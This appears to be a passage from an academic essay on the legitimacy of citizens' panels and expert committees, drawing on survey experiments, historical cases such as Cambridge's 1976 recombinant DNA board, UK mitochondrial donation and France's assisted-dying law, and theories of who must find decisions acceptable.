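Whether people accept a panel's involvement matters most when they dislike the outcome, since winners rarely complain about the procedure. Germann and colleagues therefore designed a survey experiment in which every respondent got an outcome they disliked. In the winter of 2020–21 they asked 1,309 Irish adults about a plan to pay every adult €200 a week in place of most welfare benefits. Ireland had already held several official panels, and around two-thirds of its voters had heard of the best-known one, so the idea of a panel would not have seemed strange.

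After giving their opinion of the plan, participants read an invented account of how Ireland decided on it. The decision always went against their opinion. In some versions, a citizens' assembly had first advised on the plan, and the final decision either followed or overturned its advice. Parliament made the final decision in half the versions, and voters made it by referendum in the other half. Participants then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result, both from 0 to 10. When parliament decided without an assembly, the averages were about 4.8 for fairness and 5.6 for acceptance. The table shows the change from adding an assembly, and from replacing parliament's vote with a referendum.

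| Change to the process | Effect on fairness | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly advises and the decision follows its advice | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly advises and the decision goes against its advice | +0.45 | +0.14 (too small to distinguish from zero) |
| Voters decide by referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

People on the losing side were noticeably more willing to accept a decision when it followed an assembly's advice. This effect occurred mainly among people with little trust in politicians, who are presumably the hardest to persuade to accept a decision by other means. When the final decision overturned the advice, participants still thought the process somewhat fairer than one without an assembly, but they were no more willing to accept the result. Whether parliament or the voters had overturned the advice made no clear difference.

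The design leaves some doubt about why following the advice helped. The decision went against everyone in the study, so the assembly had disagreed with them whenever the government followed its advice and agreed with them whenever the government rejected it. People may have valued the government's respect for the assembly, or they may have become less sure of their own opinion after learning that a representative group had studied the plan and reached the opposite view. The second explanation would mean that non-participants treated the assembly as a source of advice, much as those who trust "people like them" would hope.

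The referendum had a larger effect than the assembly in every comparison. This fits Lafont's view that people want a say of their own and will not be satisfied if only a sample gets one. Germann and colleagues found that ratings were highest when an assembly advised, everyone could vote, and the voters followed the assembly's advice.

In a Belgian experiment, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2026), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, surveyed 3,102 people and compared decisions by elected politicians alone with decisions that also involved a panel. A panel increased political support when the government adopted all its recommendations. When the government did not adopt them, support was lower than with no panel at all. The Irish participants had shown no such backlash. The two teams measured different things, and Belgians may also have had different expectations of panels, so either result may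 not hold elsewhere. Both teams found that a panel helps most when the government takes its advice.

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a result as legitimate "losers' consent". Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether hearing from other participants would increase it. They recruited 181 people in the United States through an online research platform and asked them to vote on three proposals, one of which was a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work. About half saw a chart that placed the interviewees according to how strongly an AI model predicted they would support each proposal, and could click on individuals to hear recorded extracts from their interviews. All participants were then told that they had lost, regardless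 of how they had voted.

The chart raised participants' trust in the decision by about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect, and their sense that they understood how the group had reached it by nearly 0.8. Its effect on their willingness to comply was about half as large and less certain. Their support for the proposals hardly changed. They trusted the decision more without coming to agree with it, which is what losers' consent requires.

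Participants who had talked to the AI interviewer felt more heard than the others, but the chart raised their trust by less. Fulay and colleagues suggest that they felt more invested in the process and so took losing harder. One participant said that when the vote went their way, "they must have listened", and that otherwise they would not have felt heard. If people judge whether anyone listened by whether they won, inviting more of them to speak could leave more of them disappointed when they lose.

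In the experiment, the researchers chose which interviewees appeared on the chart so that every participant saw a majority against their own position and lost the vote. Some participants suspected that the percentages were not real, and one felt reassured about the profiles after hearing their own recording. The recordings were genuine, but no vote could have changed the result. This technique is acceptable in a study that participants have agreed to join, but it also shows something more troubling, that a well-presented process can gain people's trust even when their votes have no effect.

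### When a company runs the panel

A company could exploit this gap between trust and real influence without faking anything. In DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz, whose organisation promotes citizens' assemblies, objects that AI companies choose the questions their panels discuss, often excluding the most important ones, and do not have to follow the advice. She adds that some of the exercises have taken place only online, drawn on narrow samples or left out people who knew little about AI. She asks whether a process that an organisation commissions to judge itself can ever be real oversight or is a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

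The forum on AI agents avoided some of these faults because a university ran it, outsiders checked the material and the samples were representative. But the companies still influenced the agenda. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, described the forum's subject as complex questions the industry was considering as it developed agents. A participant who thought companies should stop developing agents until they could control them would have had little opportunity to propose a halt.

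The strength of Chwalisz's objection depends on what the company is deciding. A firm that asks customers whether its agent should seek approval before spending their money is doing a more thorough version of ordinary market research. But if the firm asked a panel whether to release a model that might help someone attack a hospital, the panel could not consent on behalf of the hospital's patients, because the firm would have convened and briefed it and would be free to ignore it.

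Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab, works with the companies, but she too writes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and that policymakers should create a framework for involving the public. She adds that the purpose is not to slow innovation. That assurance may help persuade companies to take part, but nobody could give it for a panel on training or release, which would have to be free to recommend a delay.

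A company might benefit from asking for advice even if it rejects what it doesn't like, but the evidence is mixed. The Irish participants thought a process with a panel was a little fairer even when the panel's advice was ignored. In Belgium, ignoring a panel was worse than not having one. Both experiments were about governments, which face re-election. People might judge a company more harshly for ignoring advice, or less harshly if they never expected it to listen.

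## Ways of combining experts and citizens, and three cases

Gregg argues for combining expert committees with public deliberation but does not design a way to do so. In a footnote, he calls it "a next step" to work out how the two could operate together in particular places, on local questions. The main text says only that a decision should draw on expert opinion and the views of citizens who have deliberated. Anyone designing such a process would at least have to decide who writes the question and whose view prevails when the experts and citizens disagree.

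### Who frames the question and who prevails

Some panels resemble a trial, in which experts give evidence and citizens reach a verdict. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, ran "consensus conferences" on this model. The board chose the topic, and about fifteen lay people then decided what they wanted to know about it, questioned experts in public and wrote a report. Before the report came out, the experts could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. In a disagreement, experts therefore prevailed on facts and citizens on values. This rule is less helpful when the experts dispute the facts. If one geneticist tells a panel that gene editing rarely damages other genes, and another replies that the usual tests miss most of the damage, the lay members have to decide whom to believe.

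Citizens can instead go first, settling general values that experts then apply, as Rose proposes for AI and as NICE once did for medicines. The sponsor then frames the broad question for the citizens, and the experts frame the question in each particular case. In 2006 most members of NICE's Citizens Council thought its committees should sometimes follow the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in immediate danger whatever the cost. NICE declined, because the money would have come from the care of other, unidentified patients. That may well have been the right answer, but it means the citizens' values counted only as far as the institution agreed with them. NICE refused openly, but if experts quietly depart from the citizens' values in a particular case, outsiders will struggle to notice, since every case also depends on technical details.

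A government or legislature can instead ask for separate reports from experts and citizens. In 2002 the British government announced a scientific review of genetically modified crops, an economic study and a nationwide public debate, held the following year as *GM Nation?* The scientists found no reason to ban all such crops. Most of the roughly 37,000 people who returned feedback forms were hostile to the crops, though they had chosen to take part and were not a representative sample of the country. The government then agreed in principle to let farmers grow one variety of maize, with conditions, but the manufacturer soon abandoned that variety.

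When experts and citizens write separate reports, their disagreements become public, whereas a joint report might hide them behind vague wording. But the two groups may answer different questions, such as whether a crop is safe and whether people want it. Politicians then resolve any conflict between the reports, and they can choose whichever one suits them and present it as the view of scientists or the public as a whole.

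Sanchini would have ethicists moderate the discussion and help citizens understand and answer one another. The convenor still frames the question. Because the moderator gives no official opinion, she and the citizens cannot formally disagree, but her influence is also harder to see. In Sanchini's experiment, some effects of deliberation appeared only some time after the session, so a vote at the end of the day might not reflect all of the moderator's influence.

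### Collective reflective equilibrium

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* (Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane, 2021) gives moral philosophers a larger role. "Reflective equilibrium" is John Rawls's term for the result of adjusting one's judgements about cases and one's general principles until they fit together. For example, a person who thinks doctors should always save the most lives, but is horrified by the idea of killing one patient to give their organs to five others, has to revise the principle or the reaction. Savulescu and his colleagues propose doing something similar with a whole population's attitudes, taking the judgements from surveys.

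They apply the method to the *Moral Machine*, an online game in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when a crash was unavoidable. Players tended to save the larger group, the young over the old, and people of high social status over people of low status. Savulescu and his colleagues think policymakers should test each of these preferences against the main ethical theories, rather than copy them all into law or ignore them. Several theories support saving more people, so that preference can guide policy. No plausible theory supports saving an executive because of his status, so they would discard that preference however many people shared it.

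Age is a harder case because reasonable theories conflict. A theory that counts years of life favours the young, while one that gives each person an equal claim to be saved does not. Savulescu and his colleagues give public attitudes more weight in such conflicts, so a strong public preference could decide the matter. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age, so experts using a different method can reach a firm answer to the same question.

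In this design, researchers frame the question when they write the survey, and the philosophers overrule the public whenever they judge that no reasonable theory supports its view. This has an advantage over Gregg's procedure for discounting unreasonable views, because the philosophers have to say which theories they used and why a preference failed. But they also choose the theories. If they include enough theories, at least one will support almost any preference, and if they include only a few, they may exclude views they merely dislike. Gregg complains that Gyngell and his co-authors do not identify their own value commitments in their earlier article on gene editing. That complaint would be stronger against people who filter public opinion than against people who contribute to it.

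The *Moral Machine* also involves little public deliberation. The players reacted to pictures without hearing from engineers or each other, and any reflection came later, from the philosophers. The method could instead use the conclusions of a citizens' panel. The panel's members would have reasons of their own, and might reasonably ask why a philosopher's assessment of those reasons should override theirs.

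### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Gregg writes that expert committees and deliberative democracy have been used separately for some time, but not in the combination he proposes. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, came close to this combination in 1976. Harvard wanted to renovate a laboratory for experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying foreign genes might escape and cause disease. Some Harvard biologists raised concerns, and the city council held public hearings that summer.

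The hearings were heated. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned of a "Frankenstein" crawling out of the laboratory, and protesters carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation" (Cambridge Day, 2026). Both sides included Nobel laureates. Councillors asked whether the risk was zero, and scientists answered with probabilities, which did little to reassure people. Some scientists agreed to pause their work, but a resident who later helped to regulate the research thought this had backfired because people took it as an admission of guilt.

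The council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments and later extended it. It also appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the hazards and advise it. Science for the People's 1976 account, *Current Opinion*, reports that the council appointed nine people, none of them a research scientist. Later accounts give seven or eight. The members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a doctor, a scholar of urban development and a clerk at a company that made typewriter ribbons.

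Scientists had already produced detailed advice, so the city did not need to appoint its own expert committee. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, they had tried to rank experiments by risk and match precautions to each level. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that pays for much American medical research, issued stricter and more detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4, and Harvard's new laboratory would be P3. The board met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from both sides, like a jury.

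Its task was to assess hazards, which left out much of what troubled people about genetic engineering. A resident who thought people should not redesign living things at all would have had little to say to a board concerned with leaks from laboratories. The biochemist Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the first warnings about the research, defended this approach in a talk reprinted in the U.S. House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). She thought the public should also discuss how people might eventually use the knowledge, but in a broader setting than a debate about laboratory safety. That division of labour is sensible if the broader discussion takes place.

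In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with additional safeguards. Probably the most important safeguard, according to Dalton's report on the council meeting, *DNA, Eventually*, was a rule that P3 experiments use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. The chairman, Daniel Hayes, said this added "one more caution on the experiment, at not much trouble to the researcher". The biochemist Matthew Meselson supported the research, and his only reservation was that the rule was stricter than other laboratories had to follow. The council put the recommendations into law that year. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city also went beyond the NIH by requiring safety training and giving laboratory technicians seats on the committees that oversaw the work.

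The citizens therefore confirmed the main expert advice and tightened it a little. A University of Michigan study had already proposed their rule about weakened bacteria. The council made a bigger change by turning the guidelines into law. The NIH could withdraw its grants from a university that broke them, but had no power over research it did not fund. In 1981 the council extended the city's rules to private firms. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance Cambridge MA* (2022) includes a clause that keeps the guidelines in force in the city even if the NIH abolishes them.

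Singer thought the board's report should end doubts about whether lay people could deal with complex technical issues. The report is good evidence that a small group could master one such issue in four months. But Singer also supported the guidelines the board endorsed, and scientists might have been slower to praise the board's competence if it had recommended a ban.

George Wald's reaction is better evidence of legitimacy. Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, opposed the research both before and after the board reported. Dalton reports that he nevertheless told the council that the board had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself" and had used sober judgement. This is close to what Gregg hopes for from a losing side, although praising the board was easier for Wald than obeying it would have been, since he did not have to do anything he thought wrong.

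Mayor Vellucci is a less straightforward example. He wanted to extend the moratorium by 90 days but got only 30, then joined the council in passing the 1977 law. In 1981 he cast the only vote against extending the law to companies, saying he had always felt that DNA work did not belong in a city of 100,000 people (The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). When the biotechnology firm Biogen opened a laboratory in the city, he said he had no fear of recombinant DNA "as long as it paid taxes" (*From Controversy to Cure*). If he meant it, he may have accepted the research more because of the tax revenue than because of the board.

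Historians have since argued that the rules helped to attract the industry. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, call Cambridge's ordinance the most restrictive in the country and credit it with making the city unexpectedly friendly to business. Scheffler, in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local regulation around Boston enabled commercial biotechnology rather than hindering it. About 130 companies now hold permits for biological research in the city, and nobody has linked a public health crisis to recombinant DNA. The council could not have known in 1977 that the record would be this good, and the record does not show that the citizens' extra precautions were necessary, since the research may have been safe without them.

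### Mitochondrial donation in the United Kingdom

In Cambridge the experts gave evidence to the citizens, who advised the council. In Britain's decision on mitochondrial donation, a regulator consulted both groups and advised the government. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and contain a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause deafness, diabetes, muscle wasting and a fatal brain disease in infants. Doctors can keep a mother from passing them on by moving the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. A girl born this way could pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

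Gregg mentions the technique as an example of how people weigh risks against benefits. He cites an estimate that it would allow about 2,500 women in the United Kingdom to have genetically related children without these diseases. Without it, many of these women would have children anyway, and some of the children would be ill. People who accept all of this may still disagree about whether to change what future generations inherit, or whether doctors should be allowed to destroy an embryo in the process.

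Parliament had amended the law in 2008 so that ministers could later permit the technique by regulation, if both houses agreed. Ministers now had to decide whether to do so. Scientists working for the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics, reviewed the safety evidence in 2011, 2013 and 2014. They found no evidence that the technique was unsafe but asked for further experiments. In 2012 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, concluded that families could ethically use it if research showed it was safe and effective enough.

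Also in 2012, the government asked the HFEA to find out what the public thought. The HFEA held workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London, where small groups met twice to learn about the technique and discuss it. It also commissioned a survey of about a thousand people, held public meetings, spoke to patients and published a questionnaire that anyone could answer. The workshops and the survey found broad support for the technique, but more people who answered the open questionnaire opposed it than supported it.

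The HFEA had to combine these results, and in 2013 it told ministers that the public generally supported mitochondrial donation, provided there were strict safeguards. This was a fair conclusion about the population, because the people who answered the questionnaire had selected themselves. But such a questionnaire can also reach people with strong objections, who will have to live with a decision they think wrong and may be missing from a random sample of thirty. A regulator should record that they are a minority, but should not treat their answers as a sampling error.

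In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. Members of Parliament could vote according to their consciences but could not amend the regulations, which the Commons debated for only ninety minutes. The government had said it did not regard the technique as genetic modification, because it left the nuclear DNA unaltered. Robert Winston, a fertility specialist who supported mitochondrial donation, objected that it plainly was genetic modification. They disagreed about the definition of genetic modification rather than about the facts, but the definition affected what people thought they were being asked to permit.

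There is little evidence that the public dialogue changed the decision. The experts were already in favour, the participants mostly agreed with them, and Parliament then did what both had recommended. The dialogue may have made ministers more willing to put the matter to a vote, but nobody knows whether they would have done so without it.

It is also hard to tell how far the opponents accepted the result. The Catholic bishops of England and Wales opposed the technique in principle, while the Church of England wanted more research first. Neither has forced Parliament to reopen the question. They may regard the procedure as fair, or they may have seen no chance of winning after such large majorities. The technique has also remained rare, which gives opponents fewer occasions to protest.

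In 2015 Parliament made the binding decision to let clinics use mitochondrial donation, and left much of the rest to experts. The HFEA waited for another scientific review in 2016 before it would accept applications, licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and considers each patient separately. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that seven women had given birth to eight babies. The babies had either no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA or too little for doctors to expect it to cause disease. The births support the experts' judgement that the technique could work, though it is too early to know about effects later in life. Parliament's right to permit the technique does not depend on these results, so the vote would have been just as legitimate if one of the babies had been seriously ill.

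### Assisted dying in France

France's parliament received separate advice from an ethics committee and a citizens' convention on whether doctors should be able to help patients die. Since 2016 the law had allowed doctors to sedate some dying patients until death but not to give them a lethal drug. In September 2022 the national ethics committee, whose members include doctors, scientists, lawyers and philosophers, published its Opinion 139. Most members thought France could ethically permit assisted dying, under strict conditions, for patients whose illness threatened their lives in the medium term. Eight members recorded reservations. The committee also called for a national debate, and President Emmanuel Macron announced a citizens' convention the same day.

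The prime minister asked the convention whether the framework for the end of life suited the different situations people faced, or whether France should change it. This question was more open than the one in Cambridge or Britain, because members could recommend better care without any form of assisted dying. An official assembly representing employers, unions and other groups ran the convention with a steering committee that included members of the ethics committee. From December 2022 to April 2023, 184 residents selected by lot met over nine weekends. About 76% of those who voted supported some form of assisted dying.

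On the main question, the citizens confirmed what the committee had advised a few months earlier. In 2013, however, most of the ethics committee had opposed legalising assisted suicide, while a panel of eighteen citizens it had convened supported it. The 2016 law did not permit assisted suicide. Macron acted only after the committee had changed its position, and the later citizens' panel, which agreed with the committee, led to a bill. This does not show that the committee had a veto, because the president and public debate had changed too.

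Macron outlined the bill in March 2024, but it lapsed when he dissolved the National Assembly that June. Olivier Falorni, a member of the Assembly, introduced a new version in 2025. The Senate rejected it three times and a joint committee of the two chambers failed to agree on a compromise, as Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026) reports. The Assembly, which can make the final decision if the government asks it to, passed the bill on 15 July 2026. The figures for the Assembly's four votes come from La Gazette France's *Fin de vie* (2026) and Xinhua.

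| Vote in the National Assembly | For | Against | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading, May 2025 | 305 | 199 | 106 |
| Second reading, February 2026 | 299 | 226 | 73 |
| Third reading, mid-2026 | 295 | 232 | 63 |
| Final vote, 15 July 2026 | 291 | 241 | 50 |

Opposition to the bill grew at each vote, which would be surprising if a long and inclusive procedure gradually reconciled people to the result. After the second vote, Catholic family associations said that members of parliament were becoming aware of the bill's serious consequences (Tahiti Infos' *Fin de vie* (2026)). The convention had ended three years earlier, so any authority it had may have faded, or it may never have had much effect on members.

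The details of the law differ from both sets of advice. The convention's most popular option, with about 40% of votes, was to let patients choose between taking the drug themselves and having someone else give it to them. About 28% wanted patients to take it themselves unless they were physically unable to. The ethics committee also started from self-administration, and its members disagreed about making an exception for people who could not manage it. In February 2026 the Assembly narrowly adopted amendments giving patients a free choice, but reversed them after several members said they could no longer support the bill, according to Tahiti Infos. The final law requires patients to take the drug themselves unless they are physically incapable, in which case a doctor or nurse may give it. The need for a majority in the Assembly mattered more than the convention's most popular option.

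The law is in one respect broader than the committee's opinion on who qualifies. The national health authority advised in 2025 that doctors could not reliably determine whether a patient would die in the "medium term", and suggested a definition based on irreversible decline. Vidal's *La proposition de loi sur l'aide à mourir définitivement adoptée* (2026) lists the resulting conditions. A patient must be an adult citizen or settled resident, be able to express a free and informed wish, and have an incurable, life-threatening illness in an advanced or terminal phase. The illness must also cause suffering that treatment cannot relieve, or that the patient finds unbearable after refusing or stopping treatment. Psychological suffering alone does not qualify. The health authority was right that doctors could not apply the old criterion, but replacing it also changed who could ask to die. Philippe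 Juvin, a conservative member of the Assembly, objected that the law would cover people with several years to live.

Most of the concessions to opponents came from neither the committee nor the convention. The Assembly removed a proposed offence of obstructing assisted dying, as a gesture to them, and health workers may refuse to take part. In August the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, upheld the whole law but extended the right to refuse. Pharmacists may now decline to prepare the drug, and a private institution may decline to host the procedure if it conflicts with its mission and another provider can meet local needs (Entrevue's *Aide à mourir*). Gregg recommends loopholes like these exemptions for people whose convictions have lost.

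The Council itself then came under criticism. In *La légitimité du Conseil constitutionnel à l'épreuve de l'aide à mourir (2/2)*, Benzina (2026) examined the careers and past statements of its nine members and found several possible grounds for questioning their impartiality, depending on how strict the standard is. The Council had received five challenges to the law, one from the prime minister, whose government was divided over it. If a country adds another body to check a contested decision, people may contest that body too.

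RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026) reports that Macron said the Council's ruling completed "an exemplary democratic debate", but he had promised the reform and got it. The French Catholic Church, by contrast, called the law a grave break with the country's understanding of the human person, and Pope Leo XIV told an audience at Lourdes in September that what is legal is not necessarily moral (Aleteia's *Aide à mourir* (2026)). The Jérôme Lejeune Foundation, which also opposes the law, said it would challenge the implementing decrees in court.

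None of this means that the procedure failed by Gregg's standard, because someone can obey a law while calling it immoral, and a court challenge works within the system. Perceived legitimacy is a separate question. Five months after the vote, there was little sign that the convention had persuaded organised opponents that the decision was rightly made.

The health minister said in November that the law will apply from January 2027, and officials are still settling how it will work. Robillard's *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir* (2026) describes a draft decree from December that sets out the procedure from the patient's request to a review after the death. Nurses' unions have asked what a nurse alone with a patient should do if the drug causes convulsions or fails to kill (Boursorama, *Aide à mourir*, 2026). A separate law to expand palliative care, which relieves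 the suffering of seriously ill people, passed in May, but its decrees had not been issued either. Annie Vidal, who wrote that law, told the minister that patients would have a free choice only if the two laws took effect together (Boursorama, *Loi soins palliatifs*, 2026). The convention's members had also wanted better palliative care, and a government could follow their better-known advice on assisted dying while neglecting the rest.

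### Why three chosen cases prove little

In all three cases an elected body made the binding decision, and it permitted something that the main expert advice had already supported. The citizens agreed with that advice each time. The cases therefore can't show how a combined procedure would work if experts recommended a project and citizens wanted to stop it, or the reverse. The French disagreement of 2013 comes closest to such a conflict, and the citizens' view did not prevail.

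The cases are also famous, and people tend to remember procedures that ended well. The opinion piece Observer (2026) presents the Cambridge board as a model for governing AI, partly because the city later became a centre of biotechnology. If an experiment had made people ill, commentators might now cite the board as a warning against letting amateurs judge laboratory safety, even if its members had deliberated in the same way. *GM Nation?* also combined experts with the public, but few people recommend it as a model.

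Even an unbiased selection would leave the cause uncertain. Britain had regulated embryo research for more than twenty years before the vote on mitochondrial donation, and opinion polls in France had favoured assisted dying long before the convention met. Either parliament might have passed the same law without consulting any citizens, and nobody can observe what the opponents would then have said. To learn more, a researcher could list every combined procedure in a country over several decades, including those that governments ignored, and compare the decisions with similar ones that only experts or only politicians had prepared. Asking the losers what they thought before the result and again some years later would also help.

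The size of the community may matter too. Gregg suggests that local experience can inform national procedures, but he expects every difficulty to grow with the number of people involved. In Cambridge, opponents could attend the hearings, question the scientists and vote out the councillors who made the decision, while most people in France could only follow their convention in the news.

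## What it means for a decision to be acceptable to the people it affects

Most people in France took no part in the citizens' convention, but the law that followed governs what help any of them can get to die. Gregg would tell an opponent that such a law is acceptable because of how the country made it. He is less clear about who must be able to accept it. In his conclusion, he wants decisions to be "acceptable to all participants and affected persons" to the extent that the procedure was legitimate. But when he defends majority rule, he aims for an outcome "beyond reasonable disagreement for a majority" of these people, and shortly afterwards he says that only some reasonable people need to regard a legitimate outcome as correct.

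### Everyone, a majority or only some

Suppose a region of a million people is considering whether to build a dam. It would give clean water to 999,000 of them and prevent about twenty deaths from disease. The other 1,000 live in the valley below the dam and already have clean water. There is a one in 200 chance that the dam will burst at some point and kill all 1,000.

| Who must find the decision acceptable | What the region could do |
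|---|---|
| All participants and affected people | Build the dam only if every valley resident can accept it, and refuse to build it only if everyone who needs the water can accept that |
| A majority of them | Build the dam on any terms, even without compensation, since valley residents have 0.1% of the votes |
| Only some of them | Build the dam or refuse to, as long as some reasonable people think the choice is correct |

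Gregg's statements conflict less than the table suggests, because they are partly about different things. The "only some" passage concerns who must think a decision is correct, and he never expects the losers to think so. The passage about everyone concerns who can accept a decision because of how it was made. He could therefore say that everyone can accept the procedure, most people support the result, and some are convinced that the result is right.

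This view is coherent, but it depends entirely on the procedure, which some people will also reject. Gregg admits this and says that the decision binds even those who reject majoritarian proceduralism itself. So "acceptable to all" has to mean that everyone could or should accept the procedure, not that everyone does. Gregg gives no test for this, but other philosophers have tried to supply one.

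### Three stricter standards

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed the discourse principle, under which a rule is valid only if "all possibly affected persons could agree as participants in rational discourse" (wording from his later work, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*). In a rational discourse, anyone who can speak and act may join in, make or question any claim, and express their needs. Nobody coerces anyone, so people change their minds only because of better arguments.

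Habermas adds a more demanding principle for moral rules. Everyone concerned must be able to accept, freely and together, the rule's foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values. For laws, he requires that all citizens could agree to them in a legally organised discussion, which may include fair compromises. If the river below the dam crosses a border, foreigners living downstream count under the discourse principle but not under his principle for laws, which refers to citizens rather than everyone affected.

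Habermas originally tried to derive the moral principle from rules that people rely on whenever they argue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly anyone thinks the derivation works. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib suggested starting from openly moral premises, including respect for everyone. That seems more honest, but someone who denies those premises then has less reason to accept the principle. Gregg's procedure has the same limitation.

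In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue for reciprocity, the principle that anyone who imposes a law on others owes them reasons that they can understand and that people seeking fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. An abstract of *Deliberating about Bioethics* (1997) describes these as reasons acceptable to the people whom a decision binds.

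Gutmann and Thompson, unlike Gregg, do not think majority support is a sufficient reason. The region would have to explain to valley residents why they should bear this risk, perhaps by showing that every other site is more dangerous. Gutmann and Thompson also want decision-makers to look for a justification that minimizes their differences with opponents. If the region could offer to rehouse the residents first, it should do that rather than insist that the dam is worth their lives.

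Estlund requires a justification that is acceptable to all qualified points of view. A view need not be true to qualify, but those of racial supremacists are excluded. Estlund argues that even if the pope knows God's will, this would not entitle a state to coerce atheists for reasons drawn from Catholic doctrine. Because his test applies to the whole system, a reasonable objection to the dam would not be enough for valley residents to defeat it. They would need a qualified objection to letting the regional assembly decide such matters.

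Whether a decision counts as acceptable can depend on small differences in how the standard is worded. A valley resident could accept the dam out of concern for people without clean water, but could also reasonably refuse to risk her life for them. The dam therefore meets the standard if the reasons for it must be ones she could accept, but not if they must be ones she could not reasonably reject. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, use the lower standard for AI, asking whether affected people have good reason to accept what a system does.

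### Actual, hypothetical and procedural acceptance

Everyone's actual acceptance is not necessary to justify a decision, and it is not always enough. If the region asked the thousand residents, and all of them understood the risk and agreed to it, few people would say that the dam wronged them. But a single resident could hold out for an enormous payment, and a poor one might agree because she needed the money. People can also come to trust a decision in which their votes had no effect, as participants did in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues.

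Hypothetical acceptance means that people could agree to a decision if they were well informed and nobody had undue power over them. This standard accounts for the holdout, whose demand the other residents need not accept, and the poor resident, who might refuse if she were less desperate. The danger is that someone else decides what she would agree to. A water company could claim that any reasonable person would accept a one in 200 risk, and dismiss anyone who refused as unreasonable.

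What people say after a fair discussion is usually the best evidence of what they could accept after one, which is a good reason to hold the discussion even if no individual has a veto. Residents might reject a region's plan for a dam but accept it with a stronger wall, a warning siren and an offer to buy their houses at full price. A resident who still objected might lose, but the region would at least have addressed the objections it could do something about.

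A resident might also accept a decision solely because of how it was made. She votes in regional elections, benefits from many of the assembly's decisions and puts up with the others. But the chance of winning the next vote gives her little reason to accept a decision if she may drown before then. She could reasonably let a majority set her taxes but not the level of danger she must live with.

Gregg's limits on majority rule do not clearly protect someone who lives in the valley below the dam. He forbids using one person as an instrument for another's purposes, but the region does not use the valley residents, since the dam would supply just as much water if nobody lived below it. He also protects minorities' civil rights, but doesn't say how much risk those rights rule out.

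### Who counts as affected

Anyone who thinks it unfair that the region left the foreigners downstream out of its vote is probably relying on the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Most theories of democracy start with the citizens of a territory. Fung and Gray point out that this leaves some people with no democratic way to protect their interests, however deeply a decision affects them.

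A maxim of Roman law, much older than democratic theory, held that what touches everyone must have everyone's approval. Warren (2017) argues in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that this idea appeals to people because they want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, and without one they are subject to forces they can hardly control.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote is difficult to apply without knowing the options. If a region is choosing between a dam in one valley and no dam, people in the next valley are safe either way, but they are affected if the region could also build there. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore determines who gets a vote. The affected people can't draw it up themselves, because nobody knows who they are until there is a list.

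The philosopher Robert Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda might affect. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, he argues that this means giving a vote to nearly everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, calls this the only coherent reading of the principle, but adds that the principle then fails at its original task of setting the boundaries between groups of voters. Gregg's conclusion fits badly with Goodin's argument. Gregg says that a decision may be acceptable to all affected people without being acceptable to society as a whole, so he seems to think of them as a smaller group than society, whereas Goodin's reading makes them a much larger one.

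One could narrow the all-affected principle by counting only important interests. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* bases inclusion on people's essential interests in developing and governing themselves. This would exclude someone who merely dislikes the look of dams but include people who need clean water.

Narrowing who counts as affected can exclude too many people. According to the critique, the principle can be used to exclude people as well as include them. In Gregg's main example, a bishop who thinks germline editing wrongs embryos will never be edited himself. If his moral convictions count as interests, every citizen with an opinion is affected. But if they don't, only the families concerned have a claim to a say, and one side of the dispute loses its vote before the discussion begins. The principle is therefore more useful for identifying people who deserve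 special attention than for deciding who may vote on a country's laws.

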